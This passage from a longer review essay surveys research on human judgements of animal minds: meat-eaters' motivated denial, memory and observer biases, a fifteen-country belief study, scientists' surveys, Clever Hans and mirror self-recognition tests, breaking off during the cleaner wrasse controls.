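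People who eat meat have the opposite incentive. Most of them like animals and dislike the thought of hurting them, a conflict that psychologists call the *meat paradox*. They can reduce this conflict by deciding that the animals don't have much of a mind. *The role of meat consumption in the denial of moral status* (Loughnan, Haslam and Bastian, 2010) reports an early experiment in which participants ate either dried beef or dried nuts and then answered questions about a cow. Those who had eaten beef gave the cow a lower moral status. Eating beef also reduced how far they credited the cow with the mental states needed for suffering, though only indirectly.

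*Don't Mind Meat?* (Bastian, Loughnan and colleagues, 2012) reported three studies of Australian students. In one, 63 meat-eaters rated 32 animals on ten mental capacities, from hunger to planning, and said how willing they would be to eat each animal. The animals they were more willing to eat tended to get lower mind ratings (a correlation of −0.42). This could reflect motivated denial, in which people play down the minds of animals they want to eat, but the same correlation would appear if people avoided eating animals they already believed had minds.

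The next study was an experiment in which 66 meat-eaters saw a picture of a cow or a sheep in a field, with a note that it would spend most of its time eating grass with others of its kind. Later they saw the other species in a similar picture, with a note that it would be killed, butchered and sent to supermarkets. On average, they rated the mental capacities of the grazing animal at 4.30 out of 7 and those of the animal to be killed at 4.08.

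*Revisiting the Motivated Denial of Mind to Animals Used for Food* (Jacobs, Wang and colleagues, 2024) repeated both studies with 959 American meat-eaters. The correlation between edibility and mind was almost the same as in the original, at −0.45. In the experiment, the average mind ratings were 4.81 for the animal left to graze and 4.66 for the one going to slaughter. This difference of 0.15 on a seven-point scale is small, but there is little doubt that it is real, since the effect was 0.30 standard deviations with a confidence interval of 0.24 to 0.37. The original effect was 0.40.

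In both versions of the experiment, the animal going to slaughter always came second, so some of the drop could be due to the order. Jacobs and colleagues found that it didn't matter whether the cow or the lamb came first, but they never presented the animal going to slaughter first.

The third original study deals with this better, because every participant gave two ratings and only some expected to eat meat. The 120 students first rated a cow or a sheep. Then, with a plate of roast meat and a bowl of apples in front of them, they wrote an essay on how beef or lamb gets to the supermarket. Some expected to taste the meat and others an apple. While the experimenter fetched plates, they rated the animal they had been writing about.

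| What students expected to taste | First mind rating | Second mind rating |
|---|---|---|
| Beef or lamb | 4.31 | 4.03 |
| Apple | 4.40 | 4.38 |

Ratings fell noticeably only among students who were about to eat meat. A student's lunch has no bearing on what a cow's mind is like, so this is the best evidence that appetite affects the judgement. Unfortunately, it is also the study that Jacobs and colleagues did not repeat.

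The reason appetite has this effect is less certain. Bastian and colleagues think that denying minds to animals relieves discomfort. Students whose ratings fell further reported fewer bad feelings, but the correlation was weak (−0.19), and the meat group as a whole didn't feel significantly worse than the apple group. The researchers also considered a simpler explanation, that thinking of an animal as a product is enough to lower its rating, but rejected it because the apple group had also written about meat production without lowering their ratings much.

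*Inhuman animals* (Gradidge, Alcañiz-Colomer and Loughnan, 2023) describes a study in which participants read about an unfamiliar animal, Bennett's tree kangaroo. Participants attributed less mind to it if they learned that other people hunt it for meat than if they learned only that it was wildlife. They had no part in the hunting and so had little to feel guilty about, which makes a simpler explanation than guilt harder to dismiss.

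Gradidge and colleagues report that people also avoid information that might lead them to see more of a mind in farmed animals, but don't avoid the same kind of information about other animals. When researchers persuaded people that pigs are intelligent and sociable, those people attributed more mind to pigs but showed no more moral concern for them. For other species, however, Ragusa (2025) reports in *Why Humans Prefer Phylogenetically Closer Species* that people often feel more compassion after learning about clever octopuses or fish that care for their young.

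Nearly all these experiments average many capacities into one score. The score in the slaughter experiment includes pain, joy, planning, seeing and hearing. A lower average could therefore mean that people doubted only the cow's ability to plan, and not its ability to feel pain.

### Errors that can be checked

Leach and colleagues, at the University of Kent, wanted to know whether people judge animal minds too generously or too harshly. They couldn't check these judgements against the animals' real minds, so they checked them against evidence they had given the participants. Zoologists could change their answer on whether elephants recognise themselves in mirrors, but the researchers would still know whether a participant had just read that elephants do.

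The researchers ran nine experiments with 3,162 people. In the first six, participants learned statements about an animal, half suggesting that it had a mind (for example, that it can use tools) and half suggesting that it didn't (for example, that it can't recognise itself in a mirror). Later they wrote down what they remembered and said which statements they had seen before. The researchers subtracted memory for the "mindless" statements from memory for the "mind" statements. A score above zero meant the person remembered the animal as more like us than the evidence suggested, and a score below zero meant the reverse.

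Meat-eaters tested soon afterwards remembered more of the evidence for a mind than against it when the animal was a companion, such as a dog. When it was a food animal, such as a pig, they remembered the evidence for and against equally well. Vegetarians and vegans tended to remember more of the evidence for a mind with both companion and food animals.

Soon after reading evidence about the minds of pigs and dogs, meat-eaters had a balanced memory of the evidence about pigs but remembered the evidence about dogs as more favourable than it was. This is surprising because studies of meat-eating alone would lead a reader to expect meat-eaters to forget the evidence that pigs have minds. A week later, the memories of meat-eaters, vegetarians and vegans all showed signs of shifting against the animals. On this measure, whether people overestimate or underestimate an animal's mind depends on the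 animal, the person and how long ago they learned about it.

In the last three experiments, the researchers caused some participants to remember more of the evidence against the animals having minds. These participants then judged the animals' minds to be less sophisticated, so distorted memories can distort beliefs.

The experimenters chose the equal split between the two kinds of statement, so it isn't evidence about dogs. Someone who can't remember whether they read that dogs can do a certain thing may guess that they read it if they already have good reason to think dogs can do it. They would be wrong about the list, but perhaps not about dogs. Leach and colleagues measured people's general readiness to say "yes, I saw that" separately from their ability to tell old statements from new ones, partly to find out which of the two caused the errors. The results also may not apply to judgements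 about pain, because tool use and mirror recognition have more to do with intelligence than with experience.

### What people believe in fifteen countries

Most of this research comes from a few wealthy countries. Neldner, Maurits and colleagues (2026) interviewed 1,025 children and adolescents aged 4 to 17 and 190 adults for *Children and adults across 15 countries believe in human uniqueness of mind*. The participants lived in 33 urban and rural communities, from cities in Germany and Japan to forager communities in Namibia and the Republic of the Congo. Interviewers, most of them local, asked whether animals have thoughts and whether they have feelings. If someone said yes, they then asked whether animals think or feel like humans or differently.

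Nearly everyone granted animals some kind of mental life. According to the researchers' statistical model, a child of average age in the sample (10.8 years) had a 97% chance of saying that animals have feelings and an 88% chance of saying that they have thoughts. Children became more likely to say that animals have thoughts as they got older, which was the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Among four-year-olds, the estimated chance of saying so was 4% in one rural Indonesian community and 89% in rural communities in China and Colombia. By adulthood, it was at least 83% everywhere.

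The answers about similarity to humans were very different for thoughts and for feelings. These are the model's estimates for a child of average age:

| | Same as humans | Partly the same | Different |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals' thoughts | 9% | 13% | 78% |
| Animals' feelings | 65% | 18% | 17% |

In 31 of the 33 communities, children of this age were most likely to say that animals' thoughts are different from ours. Adults mostly agreed, though less so in rural areas (an estimated 57%) than in urban areas (80%). Adults were divided about whether animals' feelings are like ours, and rural adults were more inclined than urban adults to say they are.

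Neldner and colleagues conclude that a belief in the uniqueness of human thought may be universal. Their results are impressively consistent, but the adult samples were small, and the interview coders agreed only moderately about the answers on similarity (0.65, compared with 0.95 for the answers on whether animals have thoughts and feelings at all). The interviewers also asked about "animals" in general, so one person may have been thinking of dogs and another of fish.

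The belief that animals think differently from humans is not obviously a bias. They probably do in many ways, and "different" needn't mean "lesser". A 16-year-old in Zambia said that animals think differently because "they don't speak our language, but they understand I think". The study is therefore better evidence of people's initial assumptions about animals than of errors in their judgement.

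### The "double bias"

Chatbots make an interesting comparison because they have fluent language, which animals lack, but no animal body or evolutionary history. Chiarella, Laurenzi and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals*, argue that the public has what they call a *double bias*, attributing too little consciousness to many animals and too much to chatbots.

In surveys, people are less willing to attribute consciousness to fish than to mammals, although fish learn to avoid harm and weigh avoiding it against other needs. People accept dogs as sentient companions more readily than pigs, although the evidence for feelings in the two species is comparable. Most participants in an American study attributed at least some experience even to *large language models*, the AI systems behind chatbots. In another study, people attributed more experience to a chatbot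 when it expressed doubts about its own answers, used an emotional tone or referred to its own past.

These findings come from separate lines of research. People in one survey put fish below mammals, and people in another attributed some experience to chatbots, but this doesn't establish that people put chatbots above fish. Chiarella and colleagues say that they are not trying to decide which creatures are conscious, so a charge of bias, that people attribute "too little" or "too much" consciousness, can only be relative to the evidence that researchers consider relevant. Someone who thinks that language is the best sign of consciousness, and therefore rates a chatbot above a trout, is not contradicting their own criterion. To show an inconsistency, researchers would first have to ask people for their criteria.

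Chiarella and colleagues' explanation is more speculative. They propose a *gate effect*, in which people first look for signs of access consciousness, such as language, reasoning and self-reflection. If people find these signs, they readily attribute experience to the creature too, but if they don't, they discount whatever its body and emotions suggest. The researchers present this as a candidate mechanism, and nobody has yet tested it directly.

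Some evidence fits poorly with the idea that people must see human-like thinking in an animal before they grant it feelings. In the fifteen-country study, children commonly denied that animals have human-like thoughts but still granted them feelings, and most even said those feelings were like ours. A defender of the idea could reply that people need to see only a little thought first, or that the children were picturing dogs rather than trout. The chatbot findings raise a further difficulty because an emotional tone increased attributions, as did signs of reflection. This suggests that people may add up several kinds of cue without needing any one of them first.

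Chiarella and colleagues suggest experiments such as giving people descriptions that emphasise an octopus's distress or a chatbot's talk about itself, and measuring how their judgements change. To test whether signs of self-reflection act as a gate for signs of distress, researchers would need to vary the two kinds of cue independently for the same creature. Some participants would read about an octopus that nurses an injury, others about one that seems to monitor its own uncertainty, others about one that does both, and the rest about one that does neither. If people simply add up cues, the injury should raise their ratings by about the same amount whether or not the octopus seems to monitor its uncertainty. If there is a gate, the injury should make little difference unless the octopus also seems to monitor its uncertainty.

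## Are scientists' judgements less biased?

Researchers who study animals know far more about them than most of the people in those experiments. But experience improves judgement mainly when people find out whether they were right. A vet who suspects a fracture can check with an X-ray, whereas someone who has watched crabs for thirty years has never found out whether any of their guesses about the crabs' pain were correct.

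Zipple, Hazelwood and colleagues surveyed 100 animal behaviour researchers for *Animal emotions and consciousness* (2024). They asked administrators at American graduate departments in neuroscience, psychology, ecology and evolutionary biology to pass the survey on, and also advertised it on Twitter. The respondents included 45 graduate students, 20 postdocs and about 30 faculty. They chose to take part, so people with strong views about animal emotions are probably overrepresented. Students and faculty gave similar answers, as did neuroscientists and researchers in other fields, but this doesn't rule out that bias, because the keenest people in every group may have been the ones who replied.

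Respondents judged how many members of each group of animals have emotions and how many are conscious. The researchers defined consciousness as self-awareness, an animal's awareness of its own existence. That is narrower than subjective experience, since an animal could feel pain without being aware of itself. They left "emotion" undefined because they wanted to learn what respondents meant by it. Of the 81 people who offered a definition, 56% mentioned feelings, consciousness or something similar. So neither set of answers directly shows how many of the scientists surveyed think that fish or insects have experiences.

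| Group | Say most or all members have emotions | Same, confident respondents only | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-human primates | 98% | not given | 4.5 |
| Other mammals | 89% | 96% | 4.2 |
| Birds | 78% | 95% | 3.7 |
| Octopuses, squid and cuttlefish | 72% | 95% | 3.2 |
| Fish | 53% | 81% | 2.9 |
| Amphibians and reptiles | 49% | 85% | 2.8 |
| Insects | 25% | 45% | 2.5 |
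| Other invertebrates | 21% | 38% | 2.4 |

Fewer respondents attributed consciousness to most or all members of a group: 92% for non-human primates, 73% for other mammals, 64% for octopuses and their relatives, and 61% for birds. This is odd, because 65% of respondents said consciousness is at least somewhat necessary for emotion. If it is strictly necessary, every animal with emotions must be conscious. The definition of consciousness probably explains much of the gap. Someone might think a thrush feels fear, and is conscious in that sense, but doubt that it is aware of its own existence.

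### Reasons that are not requirements

Zipple and colleagues looked for bias by asking about the same characteristics twice. Respondents rated how important each one had been to their answers about emotion, and then how necessary it was for having emotions. Although 81% said closeness to humans on the evolutionary tree was "not at all necessary", 68% said it had been at least somewhat important to their answers. For facial expressions, the figures were 91% and 51%. At least 49% of respondents must therefore have given both answers about closeness to humans, and at least 42% both answers about facial expressions.

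| Characteristic | At least somewhat necessary | At least somewhat important to the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Domestication | 6% | 25% |
| Use of language | 15% | 44% |
| Living in groups | 34% | 60% |
| Being highly social | 46% | 67% |
| Advanced cognitive abilities | 64% | 87% |

The two kinds of answer are compatible, although Zipple and colleagues call them "logically at odds". A fire can burn without smoke, but smoke is still good evidence of fire. Similarly, a respondent could reasonably hold that emotions don't require a close relationship to humans, and also that a chimpanzee's relationship to us makes its emotions easier to infer. To show a contradiction of the kind described in the previous section, the researchers would have had to ask whether each characteristic is *evidence* of emotion, and then find people who relied on it after saying that it wasn't.

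Respondents may still have been biased in what they concluded when an animal lacked a characteristic. A bird with a stiff beak couldn't smile or frown whatever it felt, so its unchanging face is almost no evidence about its emotions. Anyone who rated birds lower for this reason would be mistaken, even though an expressive face can be decent evidence of emotion in a monkey. We can't tell from the survey answers how many respondents reasoned this way.

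Domestication is the hardest of these influences to defend. Dogs' ancestors lived with people, but that seems a poor reason to think that dogs have emotions and wolves don't. Perhaps respondents meant that they knew more about domestic animals.

### Confidence and attribution

The more confident respondents were about a group of animals, the more widely they attributed emotions within it. Across the eight groups, average confidence accounted for 92% of the variation in average attribution (R² = 0.92), and the figure was the same for consciousness. Zipple and colleagues conclude that scientists, when unsure, tend to assume that emotions and consciousness are absent. One respondent, who had answered that no animals other than humans are conscious, explained, "As far as we know. I'm a scientist, I don't guess."

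The correlation is weaker support for this than it looks. It has only eight data points, one for each group of animals, and average confidence and average attribution both fall from monkeys to insects. Anything else that declines in the same order, such as similarity to humans or the amount of research on the group, could produce both trends. The averages could also fall together without anyone assuming that emotions were absent. This would happen if everyone who felt sure about a group thought nearly all its members had emotions, and everyone who felt unsure picked an answer in the middle of the scale. Some respondents probably did answer like this, since 67% attributed emotions to at least some insects.

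Among respondents who were confident about amphibians and reptiles, 85% said that most or all of these animals have emotions, compared with 49% of all respondents. Relatedness to humans can't explain this gap, because both figures are for the same animals.

But the gap may have another explanation. Very few respondents were confident that any group lacked emotions or consciousness, perhaps because no experiment has established that an animal feels nothing. A striking result can persuade a researcher that lizards have emotions, but a disappointing one usually leaves the researcher unsure. If so, confidence and attribution would rise together even if researchers assumed nothing about the cases they were unsure of. A survey of scientists' opinions can't establish whether they *ought* to assume absence in those cases.

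Respondents who felt most comfortable describing their views at a professional meeting were more confident in those views. If the same people write most of the papers, the literature will overstate how confident researchers across the field are that animals have emotions.

Respondents also worried more about denying emotions to animals than about wrongly attributing them. While 89% agreed that ignoring emotions risks anthropodenial, 49% agreed that discussing them risks anthropomorphism. The two statements weren't quite parallel, though, because the one about anthropodenial concerned the risk of overlooking mechanisms that humans and animals share. Someone could agree with that while doubting that the animals feel anything.

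### The octopus exception

Respondents were generally less willing to attribute emotions to animals more distantly related to humans, but octopuses, squid and cuttlefish were an exception. These molluscs are much more distantly related to us than fish are, yet respondents were more willing to attribute emotions to them than to fish. Only two of the 100 respondents studied these animals, so few can have formed their opinion by working with them.

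Zipple and colleagues suggest two explanations. Regulators, especially in Europe, protect these animals in research more than they protect other invertebrates, and this may have influenced scientists' judgements. Or scientists may have learned what these animals can do from academic writing and from popular works, such as the book *Other Minds* and the film *My Octopus Teacher*. Both explanations are guesses, and they overlap, because legislators and film-makers also draw on research.

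The exception shows that scientists aren't simply ranking animals by how closely related they are to us, but they may still be judging animals by their similarity to humans. An octopus that solves puzzles and seems curious about a diver resembles us in ways that a clam does not, and 87% of respondents said that advanced cognitive abilities had influenced their answers.

### A horse that could do arithmetic

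Opinions in a survey might not matter much if scientists kept them out of their data. The best-known failure to do so involved Clever Hans, a horse who became famous in Germany in the early 1900s for answering questions in arithmetic and music theory, recognising people by name and apparently reading German. *Measuring Discrimination Abilities of Monk Parakeets Between Discreet and Continuous Quantities* (Barbay, Jaña Ubal and Sepulveda Álvarez, 2022) quotes an account of how he replied, mostly by tapping a hoof, but also by nodding, shaking his head or pointing with his nose.

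The psychologist Oskar Pfungst varied whether the questioner knew the answer and whether the horse, Hans, could see the questioner, using blinkers to block his view. Hans did well only when he could see someone who knew the answer. Pfungst found that questioners tensed slightly as they watched the hoof, then relaxed and moved their heads when the taps reached the right number, at which point Hans stopped. They didn't know they were doing this, and Pfungst found it hard to stop doing it himself even after he had worked out what was happening.

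Hans's admirers counted his taps correctly but misunderstood why the count was right. Pfungst found that Hans was reading tiny movements in people's posture, even strangers', which is also an impressive ability. This finding corrected people about which ability the horse had, but it had no bearing on whether Hans had conscious experiences.

The same problem affects working dogs. According to *Methodological Considerations in Canine Olfactory Detection Research*, a handler's belief about whether a target odour is present can affect how accurately the dog and handler detect it. Handlers may walk faster past places where they expect nothing, or linger where they know a target is hidden. Letting the dog off the leash reduces the handler's influence but doesn't remove every cue.

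Researchers can prevent such cueing by keeping the answer from anyone the animal can see. In an earlier study, African grey parrots chose the larger of two amounts of food while an experimenter who knew the answer stood behind them. Those parrots had already failed to use human gaze as a cue, but other birds might use it. Barbay and colleagues adapted the task by showing the quantities on a touchscreen that the bird could see and the experimenter couldn't. Two monk parakeets gave results similar to the parrots', so an ability doesn't always disappear under better controls.

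### Expectations in the record

Even when an animal takes no notice of the observer, expectations can affect what the observer writes down. In the early 1960s Robert Rosenthal and Kermit Fode gave psychology students rats from the same population to run through a maze, but told some students that their rats came from a "bright" strain and others that theirs were "dull". *An undergraduate classroom experiment illustrates an effect of observer bias* (Keaney, Jones and Mulder, 2024) recounts that students who expected poor performance recorded poorer performance. *Stop Fooling Yourself! (Diagnosing and Treating Confirmation Bias)* describes a later version with levers instead of mazes, in which every group of students with supposedly bright rats got better results than the groups with supposedly dull ones.

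These experiments don't show how the students' expectations affected the results. The students trained and handled the rats, so those with "bright" rats may have been gentler or more patient, and their rats may really have learned faster. Or the students may have scored doubtful cases in their rats' favour.

A flatworm experiment from the same decade makes the first explanation less likely. In the experiment, described in *Confirmation Bias in Studies of Nestmate Recognition* (van Wilgenburg and Elgar, 2013), students watched flatworms called planarians. Students who expected active worms counted an average of 18 movements and 49 turns, while those who expected sluggish worms counted one movement and 10 turns, even though the experimenters had assigned the worms at random.

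Observers can't influence an animal they watch on video. Tuyttens, de Graaf and colleagues (2014), in *Observer bias in animal behaviour research*, trained veterinary students to score behaviour, then showed them the same recordings twice, slightly altered the second time so the students wouldn't recognise them. The students got true information about the animals with one copy and false information with the other. They scored cattle as panting more heavily when they believed the day was 5 °C warmer than it was. They recorded a higher ratio of friendly to hostile interactions among pigs they believed came from stock bred for sociability. They also saw more positive emotions and fewer negative ones in hens they thought lived on an organic farm.

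The hen trial comes closest to testing judgements about experience. The size of the bias depended on what each student already thought about hens' welfare on organic and conventional farms, so the scores given by students who favour organic farming partly reflected that opinion.

Cattle do pant more in hot weather, so a farmer deciding whether to provide shade would be sensible to lean towards "yes" when unsure whether a cow is panting on a hot day. But a researcher uses the score as evidence of whether heat makes cattle pant. If the scorer has already used the temperature to decide what the cow was doing, the results will partly reflect what the scorer assumed.

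Even simple counts can be biased. Keaney and colleagues sent Australian zoology students a message suggesting that some pigeons were either starving or overfed, then had 81 of them watch the same one-minute video of about 200 birds. Each student estimated the share of the flock that was feeding and counted the pecks of two pigeons of their choice. Students who said they had expected hungry pigeons counted 11.4 pecks a minute, about four more than those who had expected full ones. Expectations had no clear effect on the estimates of the share feeding, although the researchers had thought that task would be the more subjective one.

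The students' choice of pigeons inflated all these counts. About 10% of their observations were of birds that never fed, compared with 34% of pigeons that the researchers picked at random. The randomly picked pigeons averaged only 1.3 pecks a minute.

This experiment is weaker evidence for the effect of expectations than its headline result suggests. Of the 81 students, 24 reported the opposite expectation to the one their message was meant to create. When the researchers compared students by the message they had received, which is the fair comparison because messages were randomly assigned, the difference shrank to 1.6 pecks a minute, with an interval from about 2 fewer to 5 more. Students also reported their expectations after watching the video, so some may have picked a busy pigeon and then decided that they had expected hungry birds.

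### Do professionals do the same?

Nearly all the observers in these experiments were students, and trained researchers might do better. To look for the effect in published work, Van Wilgenburg and Elgar compared studies in which observers knew which treatment each animal had received with studies in which they scored *blind*, without knowing. They chose experiments on whether ants recognise members of their own colony. Researchers put two ants together and watch for aggression, expecting much more between strangers than between nestmates. Aggression in ants can be hard to see or interpret. An ant may open its jaws as a threat, for example, but also to ask for food.

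Of 79 experiments comparing aggression towards nestmates and strangers, 29% were explicitly blind. Observers reported some aggression between nestmates in 11 of 15 blind experiments (73%) but only 9 of 42 others (21%). The difference in aggression towards strangers and nestmates averaged 2.76 standard deviations when observers knew which was which, about twice the 1.38 in blind experiments. Scientists who expected nestmates to be peaceful seem to have often missed aggression between them or called it something else.

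Nobody assigned the researchers in this comparison to score blind or not, and more careful researchers may both score blind and notice more. The difference is large, though, and there are similar differences in other fields. Keaney and colleagues cite a review of evolutionary biology in which effects were 27% larger in non-blind studies, in the direction the researchers had predicted, although some reviews elsewhere found no difference.

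Blind scoring used to be rare in research on animals. Burghardt and colleagues reviewed a sample of articles published in five animal behaviour journals between 1970 and 2010. *Research Methods for the Analysis of Visual Emotion Cues in Animals* states that 6.3% of the empirical animal studies in that review reported any blind component, compared with 47.5% in the journal *Infancy*. Researchers who study babies face much the same problem, since a baby can't describe its experience either. *Minimizing observer bias in animal behavior studies revisited* (Freeberg, Benson and Burghardt, 2024) repeated the review with articles from 2020. Reports of blind scoring and of checks between observers had become more common in all five journals, sometimes substantially, but were still less common than in *Infancy*.

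The workshop report's conclusion that the other 94% of animal studies "most likely incurred observer biases" is too strong. Some researchers score blind without reporting it, and an observer who knows which treatment an animal received can still record its behaviour accurately. But when papers don't mention blinding, readers can't tell which results to trust.

The neglect may arise partly because researchers see the problem mostly in other people. In *Opinion of applied ethologists on expectation bias*, Tuyttens, Stadig and colleagues (2016) surveyed attendees at a conference on applied animal behaviour, 39 of them before a talk and workshop on the subject and 51 afterwards. On average, respondents thought expectations had influenced their own results less than similar results by their peers, which can't be true of all of them. They rated assessments of emotional states and animal personalities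 as the most open to bias, and blinding as the most effective remedy, though often impractical.

### What blinding leaves untouched

Blinding works well when the thing to hide is a treatment. Someone can score hens on video without knowing what kind of farm the hens live on. If the hens on organic farms still seem happier, the scorer's opinion of organic farming can't be the reason.

Even with blind scoring, the scorer has to decide what a happy hen looks like. If everyone in the laboratory wrongly reads the same posture as contentment, they will make the same mistake every time and still agree closely with each other.

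Blinding is even less help when researchers compare species, because anyone watching a trout and a pig can see which is which. The habits described in the previous section, such as preferring animals that move at a human pace, can then affect the scores. Researchers could hide the species later, for instance by giving colleagues a written list of what an animal did and asking what it shows. If colleagues judged the same list to be better evidence of pain when it was labelled "monkey" than when it was labelled "crab", the difference would measure the label's effect. Some of that effect would be legitimate, since a monkey's evolutionary relationship to us is also evidence, but the comparison would at least make the assumption explicit.

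### Who benefits from the answer?

Scientists may also want a particular answer. If an animal can suffer, people have a reason to stop treating it in ways that many of them profit from or enjoy. *The Scientific Study of Consciousness Cannot and Should Not Be Morally Neutral* (Mazor, Brown and colleagues, 2023) argues that researchers may therefore face implicit pressure to choose projects and interpret results in ways that justify how society already treats animals.

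The more an animal's consciousness resembles ours, the more useful the animal is for studying consciousness, but the harder it is to justify harming it. A researcher who implants electrodes in macaques therefore has a professional reason to stress how similar they are to us and a personal reason to avoid dwelling on it.

Mazor developed the argument in 2026 with the idea of a "marketplace of rationalizations". People want to believe that they behave well, but they can't simply decide to believe it, so they look for reasons that seem objective. This creates demand for such reasons, and scientists who supply them can earn publications, grants and citations without intending to be dishonest. In most sciences, the evidence limits what they can supply. People would love to hear that they will live to 150, for example, but death rates contradict this. No observation so directly contradicts a theory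 of what it is like to be a fish.

Mazor's main example is a theory by Steve Fleming and Matthias Michel that links conscious vision to planning. They argue that planning became worthwhile around 400 million years ago, when animals moved from murky water onto land and could see much further. On this theory, most fish have no conscious visual experience. Mazor points out that few readers will mind this conclusion, and that people who eat seafood may welcome it. Descartes similarly remarked in the seventeenth century that his view of animals as automata cleared people of any suspicion of crime in eating them.

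Mazor allows that there may be good reasons to accept the theory anyway. A convenient theory can be true, and pointing out who benefits from it doesn't test its arguments. The theory is also less convenient than Mazor suggests, because it concerns vision, and a fish that saw nothing consciously might still feel a hook.

The larger claim, that the power to rationalize will be a "primary determinant" of which theories succeed, goes well beyond the evidence. Mazor cites the experiment in which students about to eat meat lowered their ratings of a cow or sheep, but the effect was small and those students weren't judging theories. The survey by Zipple and colleagues doesn't fit the claim well. Laboratories use monkeys and farms kill enormous numbers of mammals, yet 98% of the researchers attributed emotions to most or all non-human primates, and 89% did so for other mammals. Neuroscientists, who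 probably experiment on animals' brains more often than the other researchers, gave similar answers, but the sample included only 26 of them, so a modest difference could easily have gone undetected.

A defender of Mazor could reply that the pressure affects judgements where the evidence is weakest. Scientists would now look foolish if they denied that monkeys have feelings, but they can still doubt that fish and shrimp do. This reply is plausible, and worth checking by comparing how scientists who do and don't work for the fishing industry interpret the same experiments.

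Sympathy for animals can also distort judgement. In the experiment with hens, the students' opinions about farming affected the emotions they saw in the birds, and the same would presumably happen to a campaigner scoring footage from a farm they wanted to close. People who care a lot about animals are also more likely to study animal welfare.

Researchers sometimes put pressure on one another too. In 2022 a scientist published observations of monkey mothers that became attached to soft toys after being separated from their infants for a different experiment. More than 260 researchers signed a letter arguing that the separations had caused so much suffering that it was unethical to publish anything based on them. According to Zipple and colleagues, who take no side in the dispute, the letter describes primates as animals that "mourn" their dead offspring.

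The signatories were making a moral objection, which could be correct whatever its effect on research. It could still affect which findings about monkeys are published, and a young scientist might hesitate to publish a less emotional interpretation of the same behaviour. The argument also depends heavily on the word "mourn". An observer who knew nothing about the separations could time how long a mother clung to a toy, but would have to rely on something else to decide whether she was grieving.

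## How do tests designed by humans mislead about animal intelligence?

Scoring a test with a fixed pass mark depends less on opinion than watching hens and judging how happy they look. But people still choose the task, the equipment and the response that counts as a pass, and their choices tend to suit animals with good eyesight and hands. An animal can fail because of its senses, body, upbringing or lack of interest. It can also pass in a way the examiners didn't anticipate, as the horse Clever Hans did when he answered arithmetic questions by responding to his questioners' body language.

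### The mirror test

The psychologist Gordon Gallup designed the best-known of these tests to find out whether animals recognise themselves. His *Self-Recognition in Primates* (1977) describes the original experiment, in which young wild-born chimpanzees each spent ten days with a full-length mirror. At first they bobbed, called and threatened as if the reflection were another chimpanzee. After two or three days they began to use the mirror to pick food from their teeth and groom parts of their bodies they couldn't otherwise see.

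Gallup then anaesthetised the chimpanzees and painted red dye on one brow ridge and the top of the opposite ear. The dye had no smell and they couldn't feel it, so they could learn about the marks only from the mirror. They touched the marks more than 25 times as often with the mirror as without it. Chimpanzees that had never seen a mirror ignored the marks. Macaques failed the test even after three weeks with a mirror, and one tested later failed after more than 2,400 hours.

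Gallup reasons that an animal can't recognise itself in a mirror unless it already has some idea of itself. In *The Mirror Test*, Gallup, Anderson and Shillito describe self-awareness at its simplest as "the ability to become the object of your own attention". They argue that an animal with this ability can also use its own experience to infer what others want or feel.

The first step of this argument is fairly secure, since a chimpanzee that reaches for its own brow has connected the image with its own body. The later steps are much less secure, because a chimpanzee might notice that the movements it sees match those it feels itself making, and learn that a mark on the image means a mark on its skin, without thinking anything further about itself.

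Upbringing also affects the result. When Gallup and others repeated the test, wild-born chimpanzees touched the marks 13.5 times as often as chimpanzees raised in isolation. Two of three other isolated chimpanzees were housed together for three months and began to show signs of recognising themselves, while the third stayed alone and did not. Gallup thinks a sense of self develops through seeing oneself from another's point of view, but acknowledges that isolation might instead have impaired learning. Either way, a researcher who had tested only the isolated animals would have wrongly concluded that chimpanzees cannot recognise themselves.

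### Reasons for failing

Elephants failed an early mirror test in which they looked at a small mirror from inside an enclosure. In *Self-recognition in an Asian elephant* (2006), Plotnik, de Waal and Reiss tried again with three adult females at the Bronx Zoo, and one passed. According to Quanta Magazine's *A ‘Self-Aware’ Fish Raises Doubts About a Cognitive Test* (2018), the new mirror was eight feet square, so an elephant could see its whole body, and the elephants could look behind and beneath it. The researchers also tested them in pairs, so that each could compare a companion with the companion's reflection.

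The size of the mirror may well have mattered, but the researchers changed several things at once and only one elephant passed, so we can't tell how much. Plotnik suggests that elephants might also fail because they like being dirty and may not care about a mark. Gorillas avoid looking directly at one another's eyes, which could make them reluctant to study a reflection.

Dogs fail the visual mirror test, but they rely heavily on smell. The psychologist Alexandra Horowitz therefore gave dogs an "olfactory mirror", a sample of their own urine with an unfamiliar scent added. The dogs sniffed it for longer than they sniffed either their urine or the scent alone. This could mean that they noticed a change in their own smell, although Reiss doubts that it shows self-recognition. A dog might linger over a familiar smell that has changed without thinking of it as its own.

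Explanations like these can account for any animal's failure, so researchers need to test them. Gallup, Anderson and Shillito report a good way to do this. Monkeys that ignored marks on their faces did respond to marks on their wrists or bellies, which they could see without a mirror, so they weren't simply indifferent to marks. When experimenters angled two mirrors to prevent eye contact, monkeys still didn't start inspecting themselves. Other experimenters marked marmosets with chocolate, and some tried to lick it off the mirror.

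Monkeys can use mirrors to find hidden food, so their failure on the mirror test is decent evidence that they lack some ability that chimpanzees have. It doesn't show that they have no sense of self. De Waal (2019), in *Fish, mirrors, and a gradualist perspective on self-awareness*, points out that a monkey has to know whether a branch will bear its weight. He also cites an experiment in which female capuchins made about 38 times as much eye contact with their reflections as with an unfamiliar monkey, so they didn't treat the reflection as a stranger, though they may not have recognised themselves.

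### A fish passes

The cleaner wrasse is a small reef fish that eats parasites off larger fish. Kohda, Hotta and colleagues (2019), in *If a fish can pass the mark test, what are the implications*, put a brown mark resembling a parasite under the throat skin of four wrasses, where the fish could see it only in a mirror. Three of them scraped their throats a total of 37 times on the bottom of the tank or a rock. None did so when the mark was transparent or the mirror was covered.

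De Waal objected that the researchers had injected the mark, so the fish might have felt it. Macaques normally fail the mirror test, but some with head implants used a mirror to groom around the implants. Perhaps an irritation and a visible mark together help an animal connect the reflection with its own body, which it couldn't do by sight alone.

According to Hakai Magazine's *Is This Fish Self-Aware?*, Gallup objected that wrasses have a "hardwired preoccupation" with anything that looks like a parasite. He suggested to National Geographic that a wrasse scraping its throat might be trying to show another fish, the one in the mirror, that it had a parasite there.

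Kohda, Sogawa and colleagues (2022), in *Further evidence for the capacity of mirror self-recognition in cleaner fish*, repeated the test with 14 new fish, and all 14 passed. They also ran several controls:

| What the researchers changed | What the fish did |
|---|---|
| Used blue or green marks instead of brown | None of 6 scraped, though all 6 scraped when the mark was brown |
| Injected the mark about 3 mm deep instead of less than 1 mm | Scraped about equally often with and without a mirror |
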